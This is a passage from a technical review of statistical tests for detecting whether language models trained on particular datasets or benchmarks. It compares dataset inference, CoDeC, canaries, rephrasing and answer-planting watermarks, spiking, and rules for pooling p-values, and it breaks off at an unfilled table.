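If the dataset is new to the model, the example provides information about the dataset's format, style and vocabulary, and Δ is usually positive. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little information and may disrupt the model's recall of the text, so Δ is often negative. The contamination score is the percentage of texts with a negative Δ. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous. About 100 texts are enough for a stable score.

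On 13 models with public training data, CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from datasets outside it with an AUC of 99.9%. But the datasets in the training data were parts of large training corpora, such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, while the others included recent benchmarks, newly added e-books, a computer's system log and internal company chat messages. The comparison therefore can't show whether CoDeC detects training on particular texts or familiarity with a type of text.

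Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high CoDeC score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. When they fine-tuned a model on part of the knowledge benchmark MMLU, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the score was above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. CoDeC also has no null hypothesis or p-value. An auditor can calculate a confidence interval for a score of 84%, but cannot tell from it how often a model that never trained on the dataset would score that high.

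### How the methods perform on known training data

Zarzecki and colleagues tested 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests). The task was to tell whether a model had trained on a particular split of a dataset. The table adds up the results from their tables and counts ambiguous CoDeC scores as errors. The last column shows how often an auditor would have been right by always answering "not trained".

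| Data and models | LLM dataset inference | Post-hoc dataset inference | CoDeC | Always "not trained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four subsets of the Pile, Pythia | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, OLMo 2 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Medical questions, medical models | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Post-training data, Polish models | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 | 51 of 66 |
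| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |

Always answering "not trained" would have been right in 220 of the same 335 cases, more than the three methods combined got right. Only LLM dataset inference beat that rule on its own cases. It found 23 of the 48 splits that models had trained on and wrongly flagged 14 of the 96 that they had not. All 14 false positives came from three datasets, which suggests that something about those datasets caused the errors, rather than chance.

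Two of the three were MMLU and the reading comprehension benchmark DROP. LLM dataset inference flagged the training splits of both on all three sizes of OLMo 2, although Zarzecki and colleagues say that the model had not trained on them. They suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction. Such differences are a serious problem for benchmark audits, because another split of the same benchmark is often the only reference set available.

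The ground truth here is somewhat uncertain. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' technical report, lists 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of instruction data, as "decontaminated". If that cleaning missed questions from MMLU or DROP, some of the six false positives could be correct detections.

In Zarzecki and colleagues' table of results on the Pile, LLM dataset inference missed the training split of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, at all four model sizes, with p-values between 0.95 and 1.00. Their text nonetheless says that the method correctly distinguished training from test splits at every size. Maini and colleagues had detected the same subset, but found that doing so required scores based on altering the text. Zarzecki and colleagues describe using only four scores, based on token probabilities and compressed length, which probably explains the different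 result.

Post-hoc dataset inference failed when it had only as much data as a typical benchmark provides. With 2,000 texts from each subset of the Pile, it gave the right answer in 12 of 32 cases. It detected none of the 16 training splits and wrongly flagged four unseen ones. The generated endings were so poor that the text classifier recognized them with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. All four false positives came from unseen posts on the forum Hacker News, one at each model size. On these posts, adding the model's scores raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.93. The scores can therefore help recognize generated text even when the model never trained on the real text, contrary to the method's central assumption.

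Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with the endings that Zhao and colleagues had released, which came from a generator trained on nearly all of each subset. The text classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct answers rose to 23 of 32. The test produced no false positives but still detected only 7 of the 16 training splits. Zhao and colleagues had detected all four of these subsets with a Pythia model of similar size, so the rerun reproduced only part of their result.

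CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to texts from the Pile whether or not Pythia had trained on them. Common Crawl scored 86% to 88% on the training split and 84% to 86% on the test split, while proceedings of the European Parliament scored slightly higher on the test split. On the GSM8K training split, which all three OLMo 2 models had trained on, the score fell from 86% for the 1B model to 56% for the 7B model and 17% for the 13B model. By contrast, Shi and colleagues found that loss-based detection of GSM8K improved with model size. CoDeC may therefore be measuring how much a model depends on familiar patterns rather than whether it trained on the dataset.

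Zarzecki and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, whose developers have not fully disclosed their training data. LLM dataset inference flagged the GSM8K training split for every family except Gemma 3, and they infer that Gemma 3 probably did not train on it. The same test had detected that split in all three OLMo 2 models, which gives the inference some support. The Gemma 3 result also suggests that the detections in other families did not come merely from a difference between the two GSM8K splits, since that could have affected Gemma 3 too. But the test missed more than half of the trained splits overall, so the result is modest evidence that Gemma 3 did not train on the split.

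### Checks to run before trusting a result

The check that takes the least effort is to train a classifier to distinguish the suspect texts from the reference texts without using the audited model. Das and colleagues trained theirs on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, the sets differ and the auditor needs a better reference set. One solution is to select better-matched texts from a larger pool, as Shi and colleagues did with a search algorithm. Afterward, a classifier based on word counts had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.5 for every type of data.

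Passing this check rules out large differences, but a pooled test can detect small ones. Zhao and colleagues showed that ordinary dataset inference could falsely indicate that a model was trained on a blogger's posts, even with a text classifier AUC as low as 0.52. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations in membership scores corresponds to an AUC of only 0.514. With 1,000 texts on each side, the measured AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the auditor could not reliably distinguish 0.514 from 0.5. Yet a difference that small raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 30% in the previous section's example.

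The auditor should also run the full procedure on two sets that the model never saw. Splitting the reference set at random and comparing the halves, as Maini and colleagues did, can reveal mistakes in the calculations but not a difference between the suspect and reference sets, because both halves come from the reference set. Two halves of the DROP test split would probably pass, for example, even if the training split contained easier questions. The auditor learns more by comparing unseen texts that differ in the same way as the suspect and reference sets. If the reference questions are a year newer than the benchmark, the auditor can compare two other unseen batches written a year apart, which is the logic of the Wikipedia experiment.

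An auditor can also run the test on a model that predates the suspect data. Since that model cannot have trained on the data, any detection must come from differences between the texts. In one case, LLM dataset inference was applied to PLLuM, a family of Polish models. It flagged the training split of the alignment data, used in the last stage of training, for all 11 versions, with p-values that rounded to zero. The totals in the tables of Zarzecki and colleagues imply that only three versions had trained on it. Five of the other eight were base models from before instruction tuning. An auditor who tested only the three finished models would have reported three convincing detections, unaware that the test also flagged the data for models that had never trained on it.

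Zawalski and colleagues suggest Pythia as an older comparison model, and advise choosing one close to the audited model in size and architecture. This limits the choice for a frontier model. All mathematics questions may be equally difficult for an old, small model, so the comparison may miss a difference in difficulty that affects a more capable model.

Finally, the auditor should run the test on texts that the model is known to have trained on. LLM dataset inference missed the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in all seven medical models that had trained on it. Without this check, an auditor might have cleared all seven. The known texts should resemble the suspect set in type and length, since a test that detects school mathematics may still miss technical papers. If possible, they should also come from the same stage of training. For a closed model, an auditor may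 have to fine-tune an open model on the suspect set instead. If the test fails even then, the auditor should not treat a negative result on the closed model as evidence that it never trained on the set. If the test succeeds, it may still miss text that the closed model saw only once during pretraining, because a single exposure leaves a much fainter trace.

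## Planting randomness before release so that the null is known

A data owner can avoid most of the trouble with reference sets by making some arbitrary choice at random before releasing a dataset, like the coin toss between paired questions in the first section, and recording the alternatives. That choice cannot have affected the training of a model that was not trained on the published data. If a model favors the published version over the alternatives, the auditor can therefore use the known probabilities of the random choice to calculate how often this would happen by luck, without any theory of how language models score unseen text.

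### The rank-test bound

Suppose the owner prepares N candidates, picks one uniformly at random and publishes it. The auditor later computes a membership score for all N candidates, ranks them from highest to lowest, and flags the model if the published one is among the top k. If the model's training did not depend on the draw, the false positive rate is at most k/N. Zhang and colleagues give a proof, which comes down to four steps:

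1. Take any one finished model. Its scores for the N candidates are fixed numbers, so the ranking is the same whichever candidate the owner drew.
2. At most k candidates can hold the top k ranks.
3. The owner had a 1/N chance of drawing each candidate, so the chance of having drawn one of those k is at most k/N.
4. This is true of every model that the developer could have ended up with, so it is also true on average over all of them.

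The bound therefore holds even for the "bad" model described earlier. If there are too many candidates to score, as with random nine-digit article numbers, the auditor can score a random sample of the alternatives. A published number that beats 999 sampled alternatives has a p-value of 1/1,000. Tied candidates should all get the worst rank in the tie. Otherwise, if a model scored every candidate equally, they would all rank first.

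Several mistakes can break the bound:

- The owner does not draw uniformly, for example by publishing the version that reads best.
- The draw reaches the training data by another route, as in the Harry Potter example, where reviews and fan sites repeated the chosen name. Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing something that no reader would repeat, such as a random string hidden in a web page's code.
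- The auditor picks the score or the prompt after seeing where the published candidate ranks.
- The auditor counts one draw many times. An owner who pastes one random string into 1,000 documents has made one draw, not 1,000.

In each test below, the null hypothesis is that the model's training did not depend on the random draw. The table gives what an auditor should expect to see if that hypothesis is true.

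| Design | What the owner draws at random | Expected result under the null | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order test | The order of the questions | The published order is no more probable than a shuffled one | Token probabilities |
| Random canary | A string added to the documents | Its loss looks like that of other random strings | Token probabilities |
| STAMP | Which rephrasing to publish | The public version is no more probable than the private ones | Token probabilities |
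| DyePack | A target answer for each trigger phrase | The model's answers match the targets only by chance | Text only |
| Word-pair watermark | Pairs of words to bring together | The chosen pairs are no commoner in the model's writing than other pairs | Text only |
| Green-list watermark | A key that sorts words into two lists | The model's predictions fit this key no better than other keys | Text or most likely next token |

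Spiking, the last design in this section, has no null hypothesis because its purpose is to correct a benchmark score.

### The order of a benchmark

The order in which a benchmark lists its questions is often arbitrary, and a model that trained on the file may have partly memorized that order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built two tests on this idea. The simpler one joins all the questions into one text, computes its log-probability, and does the same for m random shuffles. If b of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 100 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0099, and reaching one in a million would take about a million passes through the benchmark.

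The sharded version avoids that floor. The auditor cuts the benchmark into blocks, such as 50 blocks of 20 neighboring questions, and shuffles only within each block. For each block, the auditor subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version, then uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the differences are above zero on average. Unlike the rank test, which is exact, the t-test is only approximately valid, and it assumes that the questions are independent draws from one source.

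Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. The sharded test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times. It missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In another run, where sets appeared one to seven times, the test became reliable at around four copies. The test would therefore probably miss a benchmark that appeared only once in the pretraining data.

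The order must also be random. When Oren and colleagues applied the test to the 57 subject files of MMLU, it flagged 14 of them on GPT-2 and BioMedLM, neither of which could have trained on MMLU. GPT-2 is older than the benchmark, and BioMedLM trained only on biomedical literature. They suspected that those files were not in random order and dropped them. For instance, if a file groups similar questions together, any model may assign it a higher probability than shuffled versions of the same file. On the seven other benchmarks they tried, BioMedLM's lowest p-value was 0.236, so the test produced no false positives there. Benchmark creators can remove the doubt by shuffling their questions before release and announcing that they did so.

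To detect leakage, the test also needs the developer to have kept the order during training, with neighboring questions close enough to fit in the same context window. Developers commonly shuffle fine-tuning examples, which leaves the test valid but without power. Oren and colleagues also tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of leakage. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy, and they considered this result borderline given how many tests they had run.

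### Random canaries

A canary is easier to plant than an order, because the owner only adds a string. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) append the same random sequence of characters to every document in a collection. The auditor compares the model's loss on that sequence with its loss on many other sequences drawn the same way. The p-value is the share of the other sequences with a lower loss, so the rank-test bound applies directly.

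Wei and colleagues measured the power of the test on small models trained on 100 million tokens. Marking more documents lowered the loss on the canary, with little further gain beyond about 200 documents. Longer canaries also helped, because averaging over more characters makes the losses on unused sequences less variable. The signal weakened as the training set grew, but stayed strong if the model grew with it. They also tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model whose training data included StackExchange pages containing SHA hashes, which are effectively random strings. They could reliably detect hashes that had occurred at least 90 times. If the owner of a 1,000-question benchmark attached the same canary to every question, a single complete copy would contain it 1,000 times.

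A developer can delete a conspicuous string and still train on the questions. Wei and colleagues therefore also tried swapping letters for Unicode characters that look identical. With 256 documents, this worked about as well as a random sequence of 20 characters, but when several owners used the method, they weakened one another's signals. Swapping letters also damages benchmarks, because a model reads the replacements as different tokens. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) found that such a substitution cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 52.7% to 23.6%.

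Many benchmarks include a canary but don't specify how to test for it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, named a canary in its first version without saying how a maintainer would decide that a model had reproduced it. A later version added a search for exact and near matches. The canary consists of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six further characters. If those six are uniformly random hexadecimal digits, a model that had learned the format but not the string would have one chance in 16.8 million of guessing it on each attempt. But the same canary is in both the public code repository and the unpublished part of the benchmark. A model that reproduces it has probably trained on something from the repository, so a match alone can't show that the private questions leaked.

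### Publishing one of several rephrasings

The owner can also vary the wording of the data instead of adding a string. In STAMP, a method by Rastogi and colleagues, a language model rewrites each question several times. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. For each question, the auditor subtracts the average perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of the private versions from the perplexity of the public one. The auditor then uses a paired t-test to check whether the differences are below zero on average. Comparing versions of the same question cancels most of the variation in difficulty between questions.

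Each version also has its own watermark. As the rewriting model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words more probable. Versions written with different keys therefore differ in many small word choices, and some of those choices are unusual enough that a model memorizes them more easily. In the experiments, adding the watermark lowered the p-values by factors of about 18 to 210.

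Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four benchmarks, each appearing once and making up less than 0.001% of the data. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. LLM dataset inference detected two, using other unseen questions from the same benchmarks as its reference set. Samples of 600 questions were enough for an average p-value of about 0.001, and using more than five private versions helped little. Rewriting the benchmarks barely changed the scores of five models and did not change their ranking.

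STAMP's false positive rate is less certain than these results suggest. Rastogi and colleagues ran 12 checks, half on a model that had not trained on the watermarked texts and half on texts held out from training, and no p-value fell below 0.05. But a test with a true false positive rate of 10% would pass all 12 checks about 28% of the time, if the checks were independent. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) repeated the check with many randomly drawn sets of keys and found that the rate could exceed its nominal level.

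A likely reason is that one draw decided the public version of a whole benchmark. If a model happens to assign higher probability to the green words of one key, it will assign higher probability to that version of every question, but the t-test treats the questions as independent evidence. An owner can prevent this by drawing the public version separately for each question. The draws are then independent, and if the model never saw the benchmark, each difference averages zero over its own draw.

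The private versions also help with the Harry Potter problem, because discussion of a question's subject should make all its versions more probable, not just the published one. Direct quotations of the question would still favor the published version.

### Planting answers for an auditor who sees only text

The tests so far require token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's answers. Before release, the owner chooses B trigger phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling", and adds each one to a group of questions. For each phrase, the owner picks one of the K answer options at random and labels it as correct for the whole group, whatever the true answers are. A model that trains on the file tends to learn the link between phrase and answer.

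The auditor asks the model these questions and notes its most frequent answer for each phrase. A match occurs when that answer is the phrase's target. For a model that did not train on the file, the most frequent answers are fixed before anyone considers the targets, and each target has a 1/K chance of agreeing. The probability of at least τ matches is therefore

Pr[matches ≥ τ] = Σ C(B, i) (1/K)^i (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), summed over i from τ to B,

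where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B.

For example, an owner might plant eight items, each with its own trigger phrase and a target drawn from ten equally likely options. A model that never saw the items has a 57% chance of matching at least one target, a 3.8% chance of matching at least three, and a 0.5% chance of matching at least four. An auditor who checks all eight items before deciding, and flags models with five or more matches, would falsely accuse about one clean model in 2,300.

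The owner must draw a target at random for each phrase separately, because models often have a favorite answer. Suppose a model chooses A whenever it is unsure. If the owner had made A the target for all eight phrases, this model could match every one without having seen the benchmark, and the formula would wrongly give odds of one in 100 million. If the owner drew one random target for all eight phrases, there would still be a 10% chance of drawing A and getting eight matches at once. With separate draws, a model that always answers A has exactly a one-in-ten chance of matching each target.

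Cheng and colleagues inserted trigger phrases into a tenth of the questions in the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard, then fine-tuned five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for one pass over the modified benchmarks. With eight phrases, every contaminated model matched at least seven targets, and no clean model matched more than one. With ten answer options, the false positive rate for at least seven matches out of eight is 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. With only one phrase, two of the five clean models matched the target on MMLU-Pro by chance.

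Detection was harder when they added 5,200 questions from another benchmark to the 1,500 marked ones, but every model still matched at least five of the eight targets. It was also harder with the Alpaca dataset's open-ended instructions, where the targets were opening phrases such as "Thank you for your question!" and Llama 2 matched only four of eight. The paper's table gives that result a false positive rate of 5.02%, but the formula gives 0.50%.

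These experiments covered only fine-tuning, so DyePack's power against a benchmark that appears once in pretraining data is unknown. A developer who wants to cheat could search for the trigger phrases and delete the questions that contain them. The benchmark's owner also has to publish some wrong answers, which anyone scoring models must leave out.

Huang and colleagues also need only text, but they don't use wrong answers. The owner randomly draws 250 pairs of fairly common words and has a language model edit the questions so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. The auditor asks the model under test to write 20,000 questions and finds which of the possible pairs appear together more often than expected. The p-value is the probability that a random draw of 250 pairs would include at least as many of these pairs as the owner's draw did. As in the rank-test proof, the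 model's output is fixed and only the draw is random, so the false positive rate cannot exceed the chosen threshold.

They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters for three passes over 1,000 marked questions. At a threshold of 0.05, they detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. The method still worked when the marked questions made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. Like DyePack, it has not been shown to work for pretraining.

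### Are watermark tests ready for use?

A simpler method uses the green list without private versions. Models trained on watermarked text pick up a slight preference for the green words, and researchers call such text radioactive because it leaves this trace. The auditor feeds the marked text to the model and counts how often its most likely next word is green. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a model that never saw the text should choose green words about half the time, and a binomial formula gives the p-value.

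That formula can produce false positives. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested a model that had never seen the watermarked text. Two watermarks that act on each word separately gave p-values of 0.93 and 0.76, but a third, WaterMax, which selects among whole passages, gave a p-value of one in a million. WaterMax favors passages in which the words that any good model would predict happen to be green. Ranking the owner's key against other keys would not solve this, because the text would still have been selected to suit the owner's key.

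The most thorough assessment so far is *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* by Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (July 2026). They found the binomial formula could be unreliable even for a watermark that acts on each word separately, and replaced it with a rank test against up to a million random keys. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on mixtures containing invented news stories and blog posts, varying how much text carried each key and how often the model saw it.

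The watermark test worked well only when the model trained from scratch and saw the marked texts about eight times or more. Its AUC for telling trained from untrained models was 0.57 when each marked text appeared about once and made up about 0.05% of the data, and close to 1 at about eight repetitions or more. Simple loss-based scores reached at least 0.97 in every case, but they require comparison texts that the model has not seen and don't provide a p-value. In training runs of 10 billion tokens, the watermark test could not detect a single insertion of about 500,000 tokens.

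STAMP, by contrast, detected benchmarks that appeared once in a corpus of similar size. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) also reports significant results for a paraphrase-based watermark after 5 billion tokens of further training, where each dataset made up less than 0.001% of the corpus. The comparison is indirect because the models and texts differ, but counting green words probably discards information that token probabilities preserve.

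Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that one of the two keys in their long training runs was "warm", meaning that it produced high scores even on models that had never trained on marked text. The rank-test bound still holds, because it limits the false positive rate averaged over all the keys an owner might draw. But with a warm key, the test may falsely flag many models, especially if they all derive from the same base model. Multiple positive results with the same key are therefore not independent evidence.

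Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners may need to screen out warm keys before release. An owner who does this should rank the chosen key only against keys that have passed the same screening, because the chosen key is no longer drawn uniformly from all keys.

They call watermarking promising but point to access as a further obstacle. Their test needs the model's most likely next word at every position in the owner's text, which many services make expensive or impossible to obtain. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) proposes a watermark test that needs only the text a model generates. Its p-value was 10⁻⁹⁴ after fine-tuning and still 10⁻³⁶ after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, however, it detected only 36 of 60 fine-tuned models. For now, watermarks seem more useful against a developer who fine-tunes on a dataset repeatedly than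 against one whose web crawl picked it up once.

### Spiking the training data to correct a score

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers add some test questions to their training data, choosing at random which ones to add and how many times. Because the developer knows which questions were added, they can convert a membership score into an estimated probability that any other question leaked. The aim is to estimate what the model would have scored without the leak.

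The simplest correction gives each question a weight equal to the probability that it did not leak. A combined correction keeps the model's actual result for questions that probably did not leak and substitutes a predicted result for those that probably did. If cᵢ is the estimated probability that question i leaked, yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the predicted chance of a correct answer without the leak, the corrected score is the average of

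cᵢqᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ.

Suppose that 30 of 100 questions leaked, and that the model answers 95% of those correctly and 50% of the rest. Its raw score is 63.5%. Dropping the leaked questions gives 50%, which is right if they were about as hard as the rest. But if they were harder, and the model would have answered only 20% of them correctly without the leak, the true score is 41%. A correction can recover that score only by predicting how the model would have done on the leaked questions had it not seen them.

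Wei and colleagues tested the corrections on the Hubble models, which come in pairs trained on the same data, except that one model in each pair was also trained on known test questions. They used the 8-billion-parameter pair and simulated tests of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked. On MMLU, when leaked questions were repeated 64 or 256 times, the raw score was typically off by 13.1 percentage points and the combined correction by 1.8. When leaked questions appeared only once, the correction increased the error from 1.8 points to 2.3. The hardest case was a leak of difficult questions, where the error was 29.2 points without correction and 10.5 with the best method.

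The simple weighting needed only about 10 spiked questions, while predicting the missing answers took several hundred. Spiking with Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as spiking with questions from the benchmark, so a developer may be able to prepare for benchmarks that do not exist yet. The simulations covered only exact copies and left out ordinary variation between training runs, which would add to the error in practice.

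Spiking requires the developer's cooperation, so it cannot expose a developer who hides a leak. It could still help an outside auditor if the developer publishes the list of spiked texts. The auditor would then know which texts appeared in the model's training data once, four times or sixteen times, and could use them to measure the power of a test on that model.

### Data that is already public

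None of these designs works if it is added after a model has trained on the data. An owner who puts a canary in a benchmark today can test whether future models train on the new file, but the test will not detect training on earlier copies, which remain in web archives without the canary.

The owner also cannot create private alternatives after release by rephrasing the published text, because a simple classifier can tell human originals from a language model's rephrasings (Zhao and colleagues). Rastogi and colleagues found that such a classifier did no better than chance when both versions were rephrasings written with different keys. Models also tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text, so comparing originals with later rephrasings can miss real training or suggest training that never happened.

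An auditor of older data can look for randomness that is there by accident, such as the hashes in BLOOM's training data or the order of benchmark questions that were shuffled before release. For new benchmarks, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends holding back a randomly chosen share of the questions as a matched twin, which takes little effort and gives later auditors a fair comparison. It notes that the widely used benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no such twin. Hazardous documents that scientists published over decades are unlikely to have one either, because the scientists weren't planning for an audit.

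## Choosing a rule for pooling the scores

Whether the comparison comes from a reference set or from randomness planted before release, the auditor ends up with hundreds of scores or p-values and needs a pooling rule to combine them into one result. If the texts are independent and each p-value is valid, as we assume for now, every rule below has an acceptable false positive rate as long as the auditor chose it in advance. The rules differ greatly in power because each suits a different pattern of training signals.

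### Four rules

The simplest rule is the t-test used in LLM dataset inference, which compares the average scores of two sets of texts. With a hundred or more texts in each set, the t-statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, unless a few extreme scores dominate.

The other three rules start from a p-value for each text, such as one from a rank test against private versions of a question.

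Stouffer's rule converts each p-value into a z-score, z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.05 becomes 1.64 and 0.95 becomes −1.64. Under the null hypothesis each z-score has a variance of 1, so the sum of n of them has a variance of n, and dividing the sum by √n gives a standard normal variable.

Fisher's rule adds the logarithms of the p-values, which is equivalent to multiplying the p-values, so one p-value of 0.01 counts as much as two of 0.1. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, then −2 ln p has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of k independent such terms has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

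The last rule, the Bonferroni correction, uses only the smallest p-value, p, and multiplies it by the number of texts, n. If the texts are independent, the exact value is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly lower.

| Rule | Statistic | Under the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Difference in averages ÷ its standard error | Roughly standard normal |
| Stouffer | Σzᵢ / √n | Standard normal |
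| Weighted Stouffer | Σwᵢzᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²) | Standard normal |
| Fisher | −2 Σ ln pᵢ | Chi-squared, 2n degrees of freedom |
| Smallest p-value | n × smallest pᵢ | Below α with probability at most α |

All of these rules predate language models by decades. Cousins (2007), in *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values*, traces Stouffer's rule to a footnote in a 1949 study of American soldiers. In Cousins's view, asking how best to combine p-values is an ill-posed question, because the best rule depends on what the auditor expects to find if the null hypothesis is false.

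### Which signals each rule detects best

If the auditor knows the exact probability of every result under both hypotheses, the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed scores if the model trained on the suspect set, divided by their probability if it did not. When the texts are independent under both hypotheses, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per text.

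If training raises every z-score by the same amount μ, each text contributes μzᵢ − μ²/2 to the log-likelihood ratio, so the ratio depends on the data only through the sum of the z-scores. Stouffer's rule is therefore the best possible test for a small, even shift. The mean-score rule is nearly equivalent if the scores are normal and the reference set is large.

*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) shows that Fisher's rule is the likelihood-ratio test, and therefore the best choice, when the p-values under the alternative have the density apᵃ⁻¹, with 0 < a < 1. This density rises steeply near zero, so it produces more very small p-values than an even shift would.

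If exactly one text leaked, and we don't know which, the likelihood ratio is the average of exp(μzᵢ − μ²/2) over all the texts. When μ is large, the highest z-score dominates this average, so the smallest p-value contains nearly all the evidence. The smallest-p rule can therefore be nearly optimal, even though Heard and Rubin-Delanchy consider it hard to justify because it is exactly optimal only for an odd alternative in which the other p-values must all exceed the smallest one. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) studied large regression problems and found that tests based on sums are close to optimal when the number of real effects is at least about the square root of the number tested. They found that separate tests with a correction for multiple testing are optimal when it is no more than about the fourth root. For 1,000 texts, those limits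 would be about 32 and 6 leaked texts, although results for regression are only a rough guide to an audit. Higher criticism, which counts moderately small p-values, is designed for cases in between.

The following example compares the rules on 1,000 texts at a threshold of 0.05. In the first case, all the texts have leaked, and each z-score rises by 0.1. In the second, only ten have leaked, but the developer repeated them so often that their z-scores rise by 4.

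| Rule | Power: all texts shifted by 0.1 | Power: ten texts shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 94% | 35% |
| Fisher | 89% | 91% |
| Smallest p-value | 7% | Over 99% |

Fisher's rule is a reasonable compromise, but when all the scores shift by the same small amount, it needs about 23% more texts than Stouffer's rule to reach the same power. In most published results on pretraining, the signals are weak and spread over many texts, so Stouffer's rule or the mean score is usually the better choice for an auditor who suspects that a whole benchmark leaked.

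Signals can vary more within a long document. Niu and colleagues split arXiv papers into eight passages and compared ways of pooling the passage scores into one score per paper. An average, a rank test, and a Cauchy rule that emphasizes very small p-values all had AUCs of about 0.76. But at a 1% false positive rate, the Cauchy rule caught 15.6% of members, compared with 7.4% for the average and 6.4% for the rank test. An auditor could use one rule within documents and another across them.

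For whole collections, Niu and colleagues compare the full distributions of document scores instead of the averages, using a measure called energy distance. This can detect a difference in the spread of the scores even when the averages are the same. However, it can also flag a suspect set that looks less like training data than the reference set does, so a positive result does not show the direction of the difference.

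### Five p-values, three answers

Suppose that five texts have p-values of 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. This worked example gives three different results:

- Stouffer: the z-scores are 1.75, 1.28, 0.84, 0.52 and 0. They add up to 4.40, and dividing by √5 gives 1.97, so the pooled p-value is about 0.025.
- Fisher: the product of the p-values is 0.00012, and −2 times its logarithm is 18.06. With ten degrees of freedom, the pooled p-value is about 0.054.
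- Bonferroni: five times 0.04 is 0.20.

No text provides strong evidence on its own, but all five p-values are at most 0.5. Stouffer's rule gives the most weight to this consistency. Fisher's rule is more sensitive to very small p-values, and there are none here. Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value, so its result would be the same if the other four were all 0.9.

With p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the order reverses. Stouffer's rule gives 0.083, Fisher's 0.036 and Bonferroni 0.005. Stouffer's rule also lets high p-values offset low ones. It combines 0.999 and 0.001 into 0.5, while Fisher's rule combines them into 0.008. Under Stouffer's rule, a badly scanned document with unusually high loss could therefore hide a strong detection.

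An auditor who computes all three results and reports only the 0.025 is cheating, just like one who tries several scores and reports only the best. The real false positive rate is then above 5% and could be as high as 15%. Multiplying the lowest result by three would be valid, but it gives 0.074 here.

P-values from ranking a text against a few alternatives cause another problem, because they can take only a few values. With nine alternatives per question, the possible p-values are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A single p-value of 1 turns Stouffer's sum into minus infinity. Fisher's rule still works but loses power. For 100 questions, its statistic should average 200 under the null hypothesis and must reach 234 for significance at 0.05. With these coarse p-values, it averages only 158 under the null. The auditor can fix both problems by using the middle of each step, such as 0.05 instead of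 0.1, and simulating the null distribution from the ten possible values. Pooling coarse p-values need not lose much information. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) found that well-chosen rules for combining 100 p-values from simulated binomial counts had almost the same power as the best possible test on the counts themselves.

### How many texts an audit needs

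If scores are normal with equal spread in both groups, an AUC corresponds to a shift of d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) standard deviations. To detect that shift by comparing average scores, the auditor needs

n = 2(1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

texts in each group. The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at 0.05, and the 0.842 provides 80% power. The last column of this worked example lists real scores of about each strength.

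| AUC for one text | Shift in standard deviations | Texts in each group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
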